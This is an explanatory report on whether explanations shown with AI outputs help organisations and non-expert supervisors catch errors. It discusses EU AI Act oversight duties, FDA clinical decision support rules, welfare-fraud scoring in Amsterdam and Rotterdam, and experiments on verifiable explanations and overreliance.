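# Whether explanations let organisations and non-experts supervise AI systems

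## What supervision and explanation mean

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Many assign a person to supervise the system, which EU law requires for uses it classes as high-risk. To help that person, the system often shows an explanation next to its output. Whether these explanations let people, especially non-experts, notice when a system is wrong depends first on what "supervise" and "explain" mean.

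A benefits officer who knows the eligibility rules well but has no training in statistics might see an application with a fraud score of 0.71 and a note that anything above 0.60 should go to an investigator. The screen also lists the factors behind the score: two changes of address in the past year (+0.17), a lower income than last year (+0.13), an earlier benefit claim (+0.12) and some savings (−0.03).

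The officer can check the population register to see whether the applicant moved twice. If one of the moves is a duplicate entry, the officer has found an input error and has good reason to distrust the score. The officer may also know something missing from the system's data, such as that the moves followed a divorce. But nothing on the screen helps the officer judge whether two moves should count for 0.17 or 0.05, or whether this applicant is hiding income. Finding out about hidden income takes bank statements and an interview, and the town bought the system to ration such investigations.

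Amsterdam tried something close to this in a 2023 pilot. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's Smart Check model labelled welfare applications using 15 data points and showed which data had led to the label. One employee then checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and another employee made the decision. The threshold for flagging an application was a score of 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

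### Who supervises

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the organisation that makes a system from the one that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the town is the deployer. A city that builds a model and runs it under its own name, as Amsterdam did, would fit both definitions.

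The supervisor, here the officer, is the person the deployer assigns to watch the system and to accept, correct or reject its output. The nearest official term is "operator". The European Data Protection Supervisor's guide *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses it for a person with proper training and enough authority to override the system. The AI Act uses the same word for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain.

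Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at once. The officer, for example, works with the scores and is also supposed to catch the bad ones.

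A layperson is someone without training in the subject of the decision, however much they know about AI. The officer is not a layperson on benefits, but is a non-expert on the model. A data scientist from the town's IT department would be a layperson on benefits, who could follow the statistics but couldn't tell whether a change of household affects entitlement. An explanation can be inadequate for either of them, for different reasons.

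The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a clinic whose receptionist asks a chatbot whether a patient's rash needs a doctor is a deployer, but someone who asks the same question at home is not. Much of the experimental research on explanations nevertheless uses members of the public as participants. Their behaviour is evidence about non-expert supervisors because both groups must decide whether to accept an answer presented with some supporting material. It is weaker evidence about the effects of things that come with the job, such as a caseload, a manager's reaction or the power to halt the system.

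### One output, or the system over many cases

Gaube and colleagues call work on individual outputs real-time oversight, and work on the system's record across many cases systemic oversight. Deciding what to do with one application is real-time oversight. Systemic oversight includes checking whether the scores have become less accurate since spring, whether they disadvantage some groups more than others, and whether the housing department has started using them for a purpose nobody tested. Similarly, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer does systemic oversight by watching for drift, a decline in performance over time, and retraining the system when it appears.

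Careful review of individual files cannot replace monitoring a system's results as a whole. Lighthouse Reports obtained the error counts for Amsterdam's original model. Among applicants whose applications needed no investigation, the model wrongly flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. An officer who handles only flagged files never sees that difference. Among the flagged files, 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, compared with 33% of the flags on other applicants, so an attentive officer could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

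Both sets of figures are correct. By the same counts, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled "investigation-worthy", against about 47% of the Dutch, so a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often right even though the model also flagged more innocent ones. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An explanation of a single score would not have shown these differences between the groups or the subjectivity in the labelling.

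The jobs depend on each other. An officer who keeps seeing the same odd factor can report it to whoever watches the totals, and that person can warn officers about a kind of case the system handles badly.

### How the answer came about, and whether it is right

An explanation is anything shown with an output to describe how the system reached it or why it is right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe the actual decision-making process. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of justifying a self-driving car's stop for a pedestrian as lawful and safe, without describing how its software turned camera images into braking. In credit scoring, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations alone do not empower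 consumers, and that the law should call for a justification.

The list of factors on the officer's screen may accurately describe the calculation even though the applicant is fully entitled to the benefit. Conversely, the system might cite a payslip that contradicts the application form when the applicant's previous claims actually drove the score. The officer could confirm the contradiction and act on it, but the explanation would mislead someone looking for bias in the system.

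Explanations come in several common forms.

| Form | What the officer might see | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | "Investigate: 71% certain" | How sure the system is |
| Feature importance | "Two changes of address: +0.17" | How much each input counted |
| Heat map | A scanned payslip with the employer's stamp coloured red | Which parts of an image counted |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier applications and how each ended | Precedents for comparison |
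| Written rationale | "Income fell after a second move, which suggests undeclared work" | An argument in words |
| Cited source | "March payslip, line 4: €1,450. The form declares €900" | A place to look |

Feature importance and heat maps describe how the system reached its answer, while a cited source offers evidence about the answer itself. A written rationale is harder to classify, since it may read like the system's reasoning whether or not the system reasoned that way. The distinction matters because an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer, as *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues.

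The confidence figure is a borderline case of explanation. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines it as a statistical measure of how certain or reliable a prediction is, often given as a percentage. Experimenters usually count it as part of prediction-only support, meaning the system's answer without an explanation, and test explanations against that baseline. The figure also needs to be calibrated, so that about 70 in 100 of the cases marked 70% turn out as predicted. In Amsterdam's system, a score of 0.56 could not safely be read as a 56% chance, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff had flagged only around 7% of the real population.

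Feature importance looks simpler than it is. SHAP, one of the most common methods, splits a score into an average and a contribution from each input:

score = average score + contribution of input 1 + … + contribution of input *n*

If the average in the town is 0.32, the officer's list adds up: 0.32 + 0.17 + 0.13 + 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.71. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show why it is often wrong to conclude from such a list that the score would have been 0.17 lower if the applicant had not moved. In most models the contribution of one input depends on all the others. Suppose moves raise the score mainly when income has also fallen. Removing the moves then also changes the income contribution, and the score may drop by much more than 0.17. Another applicant with the same two moves may get quite a different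 number for them.

The exception is an additive model, in which each input's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the file. Even then, the 0.17 is relative to the average applicant, who may also have moved. The 0.17 doesn't show, in any model, that moving house makes anyone more likely to commit fraud.

### One output or the whole model, built in or added afterwards

The officer's list is a local explanation, which concerns one output. The officer needs this kind to deal with an individual application. Whoever monitors the system needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general, for instance how heavily it weighs income across all applications.

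A deployer may have an explanation of how a model works overall but none for its individual decisions. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that Rotterdam used until 2021 to select benefit recipients for re-examination. The city's data scientists had ranked the model's 315 inputs by overall importance, with age among the top five. The model gave no explanation for its individual selections, so an employee who doubted one had little basis for challenging it.

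Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models, called interpretable, are simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separately learned effects of its inputs, so that staff could read the factors directly from the model. Rotterdam's model combined many decision trees into one prediction that nobody could follow. Explaining a model like that requires a second method, such as SHAP, applied afterwards.

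An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its output. One added afterwards approximates what the model did, so it may not be faithful. A readable model avoids that problem, but people may still not understand it. Buszydlik and colleagues point out that even a very simple formula becomes inscrutable with 315 inputs. They also distinguish between receiving an explanation, receiving a meaningful one, and understanding what it means. The officer's screen is designed to provide an explanation, but this doesn't ensure that the explanation is meaningful or understood.

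### Accepting and rejecting

Suppose the town's system labels 1,000 applications either "investigate" or "pass", and the officer accepts or reverses each label. The counts below are invented.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System right (900)** | 855 correct acceptances | 45 cases of underreliance |
| **System wrong (100)** | 70 cases of overreliance | 30 errors caught |

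Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. The officer in the table accepted 70% of the system's errors and overturned 5% of its correct answers. Because the system was right far more often than it was wrong, the officer overturned 45 correct answers but caught only 30 errors. The final decisions were right in 855 + 30 = 885 cases, fewer than the 900 the system would have got right alone.

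A count of caught errors is therefore not useful by itself. An officer who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors but also reject 900 correct answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that tests of people who work with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The totals also don't show the harm each mistake does. A needless investigation and an unjustified payment both count as errors, but they hurt different people.

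Filling in the table requires knowing when the system was right, which is uncertain in fraud work. An investigation may show that a flag was mistaken, but if nobody examines the applications that passed, the errors among them go undetected. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) draws a different distinction, defining over-reliance as trusting an AI that does worse than the person would have done alone. Under that definition, an officer who follows a mistaken system is not over-relying on it if they would have done no better themselves.

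Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing other information. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), contrasts it with "aversion bias", the habit of rejecting a system's suggestions on principle. Both are attitudes, whereas overreliance and underreliance are outcomes, and an outcome doesn't reliably show the attitude behind it. An officer can check a file conscientiously and still accept a wrong score because a forged payslip supports it. The EDPS guide reports that some local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding a system that sorted job seekers, so staff there may have accepted its results without trusting it. Correct acceptances don't prove that the officer checked the files either, because the officer may have approved some of the 855 unread, and the table doesn't distinguish those from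 the ones the officer checked.

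## What the law expects supervisors to be able to do

EU and US law both rely on people to catch errors made by AI systems, but they give explanations different roles. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give supervisors the means to understand and override it, and the system is still classed as high-risk however well they supervise it. US medical-device law exempts some software from regulation if a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that a supervisor should catch.

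### What the provider must build in

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable the supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the benefits officer with the fraud score of 0.71. The officer's system would probably be high-risk, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes access to essential public services.

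| Article 14(4) | What the supervisor must be able to do | What this could mean for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that the system never sees bank statements, and notice when the number of flags suddenly doubles |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Remember, forty files into the day, that a high score is not a finding of fraud |
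| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that 0.71 may not mean a 71% chance of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Pass an application that the system flagged |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation or stop it safely | Halt the scoring when the population register starts sending duplicate entries |

Only point (c) relates to explanations, by mentioning "interpretation tools" as something the supervisor might take into account. But interpreting an output correctly does not verify it, since an officer may understand exactly what 0.71 means and still not know whether it is right for this applicant. Point (a) is more relevant to catching errors, but the anomalies and unexpected performance it mentions are easier to see across hundreds of cases than in a single file.

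The Act requires people to verify individual outputs in one situation. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching faces on camera footage to a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They can at least compare the two faces without knowing how the software matched them. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 creates no similar duty for benefits, loans or job applications. Lawyers, by contrast, have a professional duty to verify what they file in court.

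Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the known risks and the oversight measures.

Other items are conditional. The provider must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. In Amsterdam, a description of performance by group could have covered the difference in false flags between applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

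The Act therefore leaves the form of the explanation open. A provider could supply feature importance, similar past cases or a readable rule. It could also leave individual outputs unexplained if deployers can interpret and use them properly without an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 don't expressly require explanations to be faithful.

This flexibility exists because the same articles cover CV-sorting software, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and no single form of explanation would suit all of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a particular decision. The drawback is that a provider may satisfy Article 13 with a list of factors that the officer then misreads.

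To prevent such misreadings, Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards" that connect the output of explanation methods to the real world. A card for the officer's list might warn against reading the 0.17 as how much the score would fall without the two moves. A provider could include such a card in the instructions for use, but Article 13 doesn't mention one.

### What the deployer must do

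The deployer chooses the supervisor. Under Article 26, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
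- keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

In the example, the town would be responsible for a duplicate entry in the population register if it controls that data. Someone could use the logs to check afterwards which flags the officer reversed. Keeping the logs for six months may not be enough in fraud work, where investigators can take longer than that to establish whether a flag was right.

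The division of duties leaves a gap around working conditions. The provider must enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, but the deployer decides how many files the officer handles in a day and how a manager reacts to an override. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. A town could argue that an officer with a training certificate and four minutes per file meets the requirement. A regulator could answer that "necessary support" includes enough time, though the Act gives no figure.

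### What the affected person can ask for

The applicant has a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

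If the town refuses a benefit, the main elements of the decision might be the income limit, a payment the applicant did not declare and the bank statement that shows it. The score's role was to trigger the investigation. The town could explain all of this clearly without anyone knowing why the score was 0.71. Article 86 therefore helps the applicant contest the decision more than it helps the officer supervise the model. It may still help supervision indirectly, because an officer who expects to give reasons has a motive to look for some besides the score.

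People disagree about how much the right will achieve. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. According to an opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc, the practical effect will probably be limited. The right covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for which the EU Court of Justice has set a standard of intelligibility. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

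### When the EU rules apply

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of the three articles.

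The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The town's fraud model, bought in 2026, might therefore have no Article 14 measures until 2030, and a private employer's unchanged CV-sorting tool might never need them. The same rules cover units sold after the date if one of the same type and model was lawfully sold before it.

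The start date for Article 86 is less clear. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A deployer that receives a request before December 2027 could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

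The Omnibus also weakened the duty of AI literacy in Article 4, which covers AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. Article 26 will still require supervisors to have the necessary competence and training. Until it applies, however, the weaker literacy duty is the only one of the two in force.

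Guidance on what competent supervision looks like is also incomplete. The amended Act calls for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but sets a deadline, 1 August 2027, only for the guidelines on how the Act fits with product-safety law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they make clear that human involvement does not affect the classification, so the town can't take its model out of the high-risk category by promising that an officer will read every file. For Article 14, deployers can turn to national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. That guideline uses the 2024 text of the Act.

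In its entry for draft standard prEN 18229-1, the Serbian standards institute ISS describes a single document covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it up. The May draft of prEN 18229-1 from the European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry lists transparency as Part 2.

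Human oversight is now covered in Part 3, the draft standard prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry by the German standards body DIN, gives the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of its public enquiry as 7 October. Providers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, but following a draft doesn't give them that presumption.

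### When US law accepts a professional's review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress passed a law that excludes clinical decision support software from that category if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of those criteria.

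Under the first three criteria, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work with medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Criterion 4, on explanation, requires that the software be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient. This review is independent only in a narrow sense, because the doctor sees the recommendation and its basis together and judges whether the basis supports it, rather than analysing the patient's case without the software's answer.

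FDA recommends supplying four kinds of information:

- **Purpose:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- **Method and validation:** a plain-language account of the approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies.
- **The patient:** relevant facts about this patient, together with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data.

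The software's purpose, inputs and validation are the same for every patient. A doctor can use them to see that the software is unsuitable for a particular patient, for example because its developers tested it on much younger people. A doctor is more likely to find a mistake in a single recommendation by checking the patient information, which might reveal that the software ranked a drug without a recent kidney test.

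The FDA recommends giving this background even if the software is complex or proprietary. Developers may use another approach if it also enables independent review. Some may need to test usability. The agency warns against information overload and advises putting the details that matter most for the decision first.

One FDA example shows how much detail the agency expects. A program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling gives its purpose, users, patient population and summary performance, but the program fails Criterion 4 because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the medical record or the radiologist's report, or which variables most influenced its suggestions. The doctor also can't see how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity, and so can't judge whether the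 results apply to other patients.

### Why urgent uses fail

Software for urgent decisions can't meet Criterion 4, because FDA considers that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore still a device, however well it explains its output. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which it says can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for the claim about urgency, but its argument about time doesn't depend on that paper.

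*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), compares otherwise similar products that differ in urgency. A program can meet Criterion 4 if it predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that chooses a care pathway can meet it for chronic low back pain, but not for acute back pain after an injury.

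These examples also involve a separate exception. Software that gives one specific answer rather than a list of options fails Criterion 3, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, including Criterion 4.

### Software for patients and caregivers

Software that advises patients or caregivers is a medical device even if it explains its recommendations, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. FDA defines health professionals as people licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers. An insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes does not qualify for the exemption because it is for patients and because the decision is urgent.

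US law protects lay users through device regulation, which can include clearance or approval before a product goes on sale, and doesn't treat an explanation as a substitute. However, FDA doesn't currently intend to enforce the device requirements for some functions, based on its understanding of their risks. A layperson may therefore use a product that FDA has not reviewed and that no professional checks. That may be reasonable where a mistake would do little harm, regardless of how well the product explains itself.

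### A treatment recommender under both laws

One of FDA's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression. It searches a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics, and shows the doctor a prioritised list. The program clearly identifies the patient information it uses, and the decision isn't urgent. FDA still treats the program as a device because the doctor can't open the full study reports, and the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or show other considerations such as the warnings on the drug labels.

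A very similar program for chemotherapy drugs passes. It gives the doctor the full reports, a short summary of each study's strength, the basis for the ranking, the studies that best match the patient and the warnings. With this material, a doctor could notice that the top-ranked drug is ranked first because of one small study, or that the patient has a condition that rules it out. FDA assumes that the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies, which may not be true in a clinic with ten-minute appointments.

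In the EU, the depression program would be high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it as a device. Its provider would then have to meet Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2028. Linking to the studies would be a good way to make the ranking interpretable, but the provider could try to comply with a feature-importance list instead. Neither would change the program's high-risk status.

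The European Union may also relax some of these duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14, among other provisions. The patient would have a right to an explanation under Article 86 only if the program also fell under Annex III.

| | EU AI Act | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| What a good explanation changes | It helps the provider comply, but the system stays high-risk | It can help take the software out of device regulation |
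| What the doctor must be able to do | Interpret, override and stop the system | Review the basis of the recommendation and avoid relying primarily on it |
| Information about the output | Explanatory information "where applicable", in no fixed form | Four recommended kinds, including facts about the patient |
| What the hospital must do | Assign competent, trained supervisors with authority and support | Nothing under Criterion 4, which concerns the software |
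| If a patient uses it at home | The patient is not a deployer, so Article 26 does not apply | It is a device whatever it explains |

For this program, the US approach gives the doctor more information for checking the ranking, because it links the ranking to evidence about the patient's condition. The EU approach puts more emphasis on who checks and whether they have the authority to act.

### Being allowed to override and knowing when to

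A person can have the legal power to override a system without being able to tell when to use it. In the earlier example with 1,000 applications, the officer could reverse any label, as Article 14(4)(d) requires, but left the final decisions worse than the system's own. An auditor who checked only for an override button, a training record and a written mandate would have found nothing wrong.

The Act makes the supervisor's task harder by aiming oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider that has met them well has probably removed the obvious errors, which leaves the supervisor with the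 ones that look plausible.

Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise harm. A court or regulator could read this as requiring results, but the Act sets no measure of effectiveness, and the standard that might provide one is still a draft.

Supervisors also need the power to override, though that power isn't enough on its own. Staff in Poland's employment service whose managers discouraged overrides could spot a wrong result and still have to leave it in place. The FDA instead asks whether the doctor has anything to check the recommendation against. Its Criterion 4 concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a program can meet it by linking to every study report, even if doctors never open them.

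## Judging whether an explanation lets someone check the output

A doctor with ten minutes for a patient is unlikely to open a study report unless reading it would settle the question faster than working out the treatment without the software. Fok and Weld generalise from this case, arguing that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easy to verify. Explanations that don't do this may still help developers debug a model or auditors inspect it.

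### Why checking has to be cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld set the goal of complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone. Suppose a system and its supervisor are each right in 80% of cases. The pair will also be right in 80% of cases if the supervisor accepts all of the system's answers or ignores them all. To do better, the supervisor has to judge each answer, accepting the good ones and rejecting the bad ones. The supervisor could do this by solving every problem again, but then the system would save no work.

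Their main example is a maze. A system is asked whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, the supervisor can verify this only by solving the maze. If the system also draws its path, the supervisor can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is quick to check even if it was slow to find. For example, a map of 50 regions can be coloured with three colours in 3⁵⁰ ways, or about 7 × 10²³. Trying them one by one to find a colouring in which all neighbouring regions differ is hopeless, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border once.

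A valid path proves that there is a way through the maze, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none, because another path may exist. Similarly, a system that flags an undeclared payment can show the officer the bank statement, but if it finds no such payment, it has nothing to show, and the officer would have to read every statement to verify that.

A small change to the question can also make the explanation useless. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to pick the nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they did not test this. The supervisor would still have to trust that each path is the shortest one to its exit. Recommendations of the best candidate or the cheapest supplier have the same problem.

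Verification also depends on what the supervisor knows. Psychologists who study group problem-solving have found that one member with the right answer can convince the others if the answer is demonstrable. This requires, among other things, that the members who couldn't solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution. Recognising a solution takes less knowledge than finding one, which is why verifiable explanations are promising for non-experts. Anyone who knows that walls block the way can check a route through a maze. A layperson with a study report can't check a drug recommendation as easily, because that requires knowing what a sound study looks like.

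Faithfulness matters less on this view. A path drawn through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, even if the system found its answer another way and drew the path afterwards. Conversely, the complete weights of a large linear model describe its calculation exactly, but nobody could use them to check an answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

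Most explanations in use describe how the system reached its answer, which can leave an error hidden. In one example, a system labels a film review positive and highlights the passages that praise the special effects and the theme. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but someone who read only the highlights would miss this. An explanation may also lead a supervisor to reject a correct answer because the system reached it for a bad reason.

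Someone who can catch every error a system makes must still find the right answer when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld describe a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% with the system. Blake, who is right half the time alone, reaches 55%. Both catch every error, so their remaining mistakes all come from solving the rejected cases themselves. A deployer with lay supervisors therefore needs someone else to handle the cases they reject.

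### Twenty-nine results and how to sort them

To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 task results from published experiments and mark whether the explanation allowed verification.

| | Pair beat both human and AI | Ambiguous | No such gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allowed verification** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Explanation did not allow it** | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes were a maze task, trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the three ambiguous results, a person and the AI together also did better than either alone, but people who saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score did too, so the explanations may have added nothing. Of the 21 results without a gain, 17 involved feature-importance explanations, for tasks such as lending and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

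This split is so clean that the sorting deserves scrutiny. Fok and Weld describe no procedure for classifying the explanations without knowing the results, and they co-authored the experiments behind two of the ambiguous ones. Some classifications could have gone the other way. For example, two experiments gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts, but the unsuccessful one is in the "no verification" group and the successful one is in the "verification" group. The successful explanations were interactive, which is a real difference, but such differences are easier to find when the results are already known.

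The table also can't fully separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the task. All five successes come from tasks with a definite answer that someone can look up or work out, while many of the failures involve predictions about people. If the task explains the difference, a deployer who buys a better explanation for a reoffending score will gain little from it.

A stronger test would measure verifiability instead of judging it by eye. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose such a measure for the justifications that language models give with their answers. Raters judge whether an answer is right, first from the answer alone and then with the justification. The score is

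¼ × (A + B + C + D)

where each letter is the share of answers that raters judge correctly with the justification, in one of four groups:

- A: wrong answers that raters accepted without it;
- B: wrong answers that they rejected without it;
- C: right answers that they rejected without it;
- D: right answers that they accepted without it.

A rater who accepts everything gets 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D, and so scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, with the largest drop on wrong answers. A more accurate system therefore doesn't necessarily provide explanations that expose its remaining errors. Other language models did most of the rating, and Zhu and colleagues found that they agreed moderately with 19 students on 40 maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification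 and 80.9% with one. The score leaves out time, so a justification could score well even if checking took as long as solving the problem.

### What happens when checking gets cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort checking took. They argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, and accept the system's answer when checking isn't worth it. Earlier experiments may have found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

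In five experiments, 731 online participants solved mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit for each maze. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always crossed a wall.

| What the experiment varied | Participants | Overreliance |
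|---|---|---|
| Drawn path or no path, in mazes of 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares | 340 | Lower with the path in the largest mazes, no clear difference in the others |
| Drawn path or the same path in words ("left, up, right…") | 340 | Lower with the drawn path |
| How visible the error was, in the largest mazes | 286 | Zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

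The participant numbers overlap because the second and third experiments reused data from earlier ones. In the fifth experiment, 76 people chose between more pay without an explanation and less pay with one. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn path than for a written one.

The finding about the written path is the most useful one for a deployer. The written path contained the same information as the drawn path, yet people who saw it accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. Presentation alone can make an explanation too much work to use. The 0% result is less certain, because only 15 people saw the blue paths. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a benefit in the medium-sized mazes but didn't find one.

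The mazes were an ideal case because every error left a visible mark in the explanation, such as a crossed wall. A list of factors next to a wrong credit score has no comparable mark. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a certain answer.

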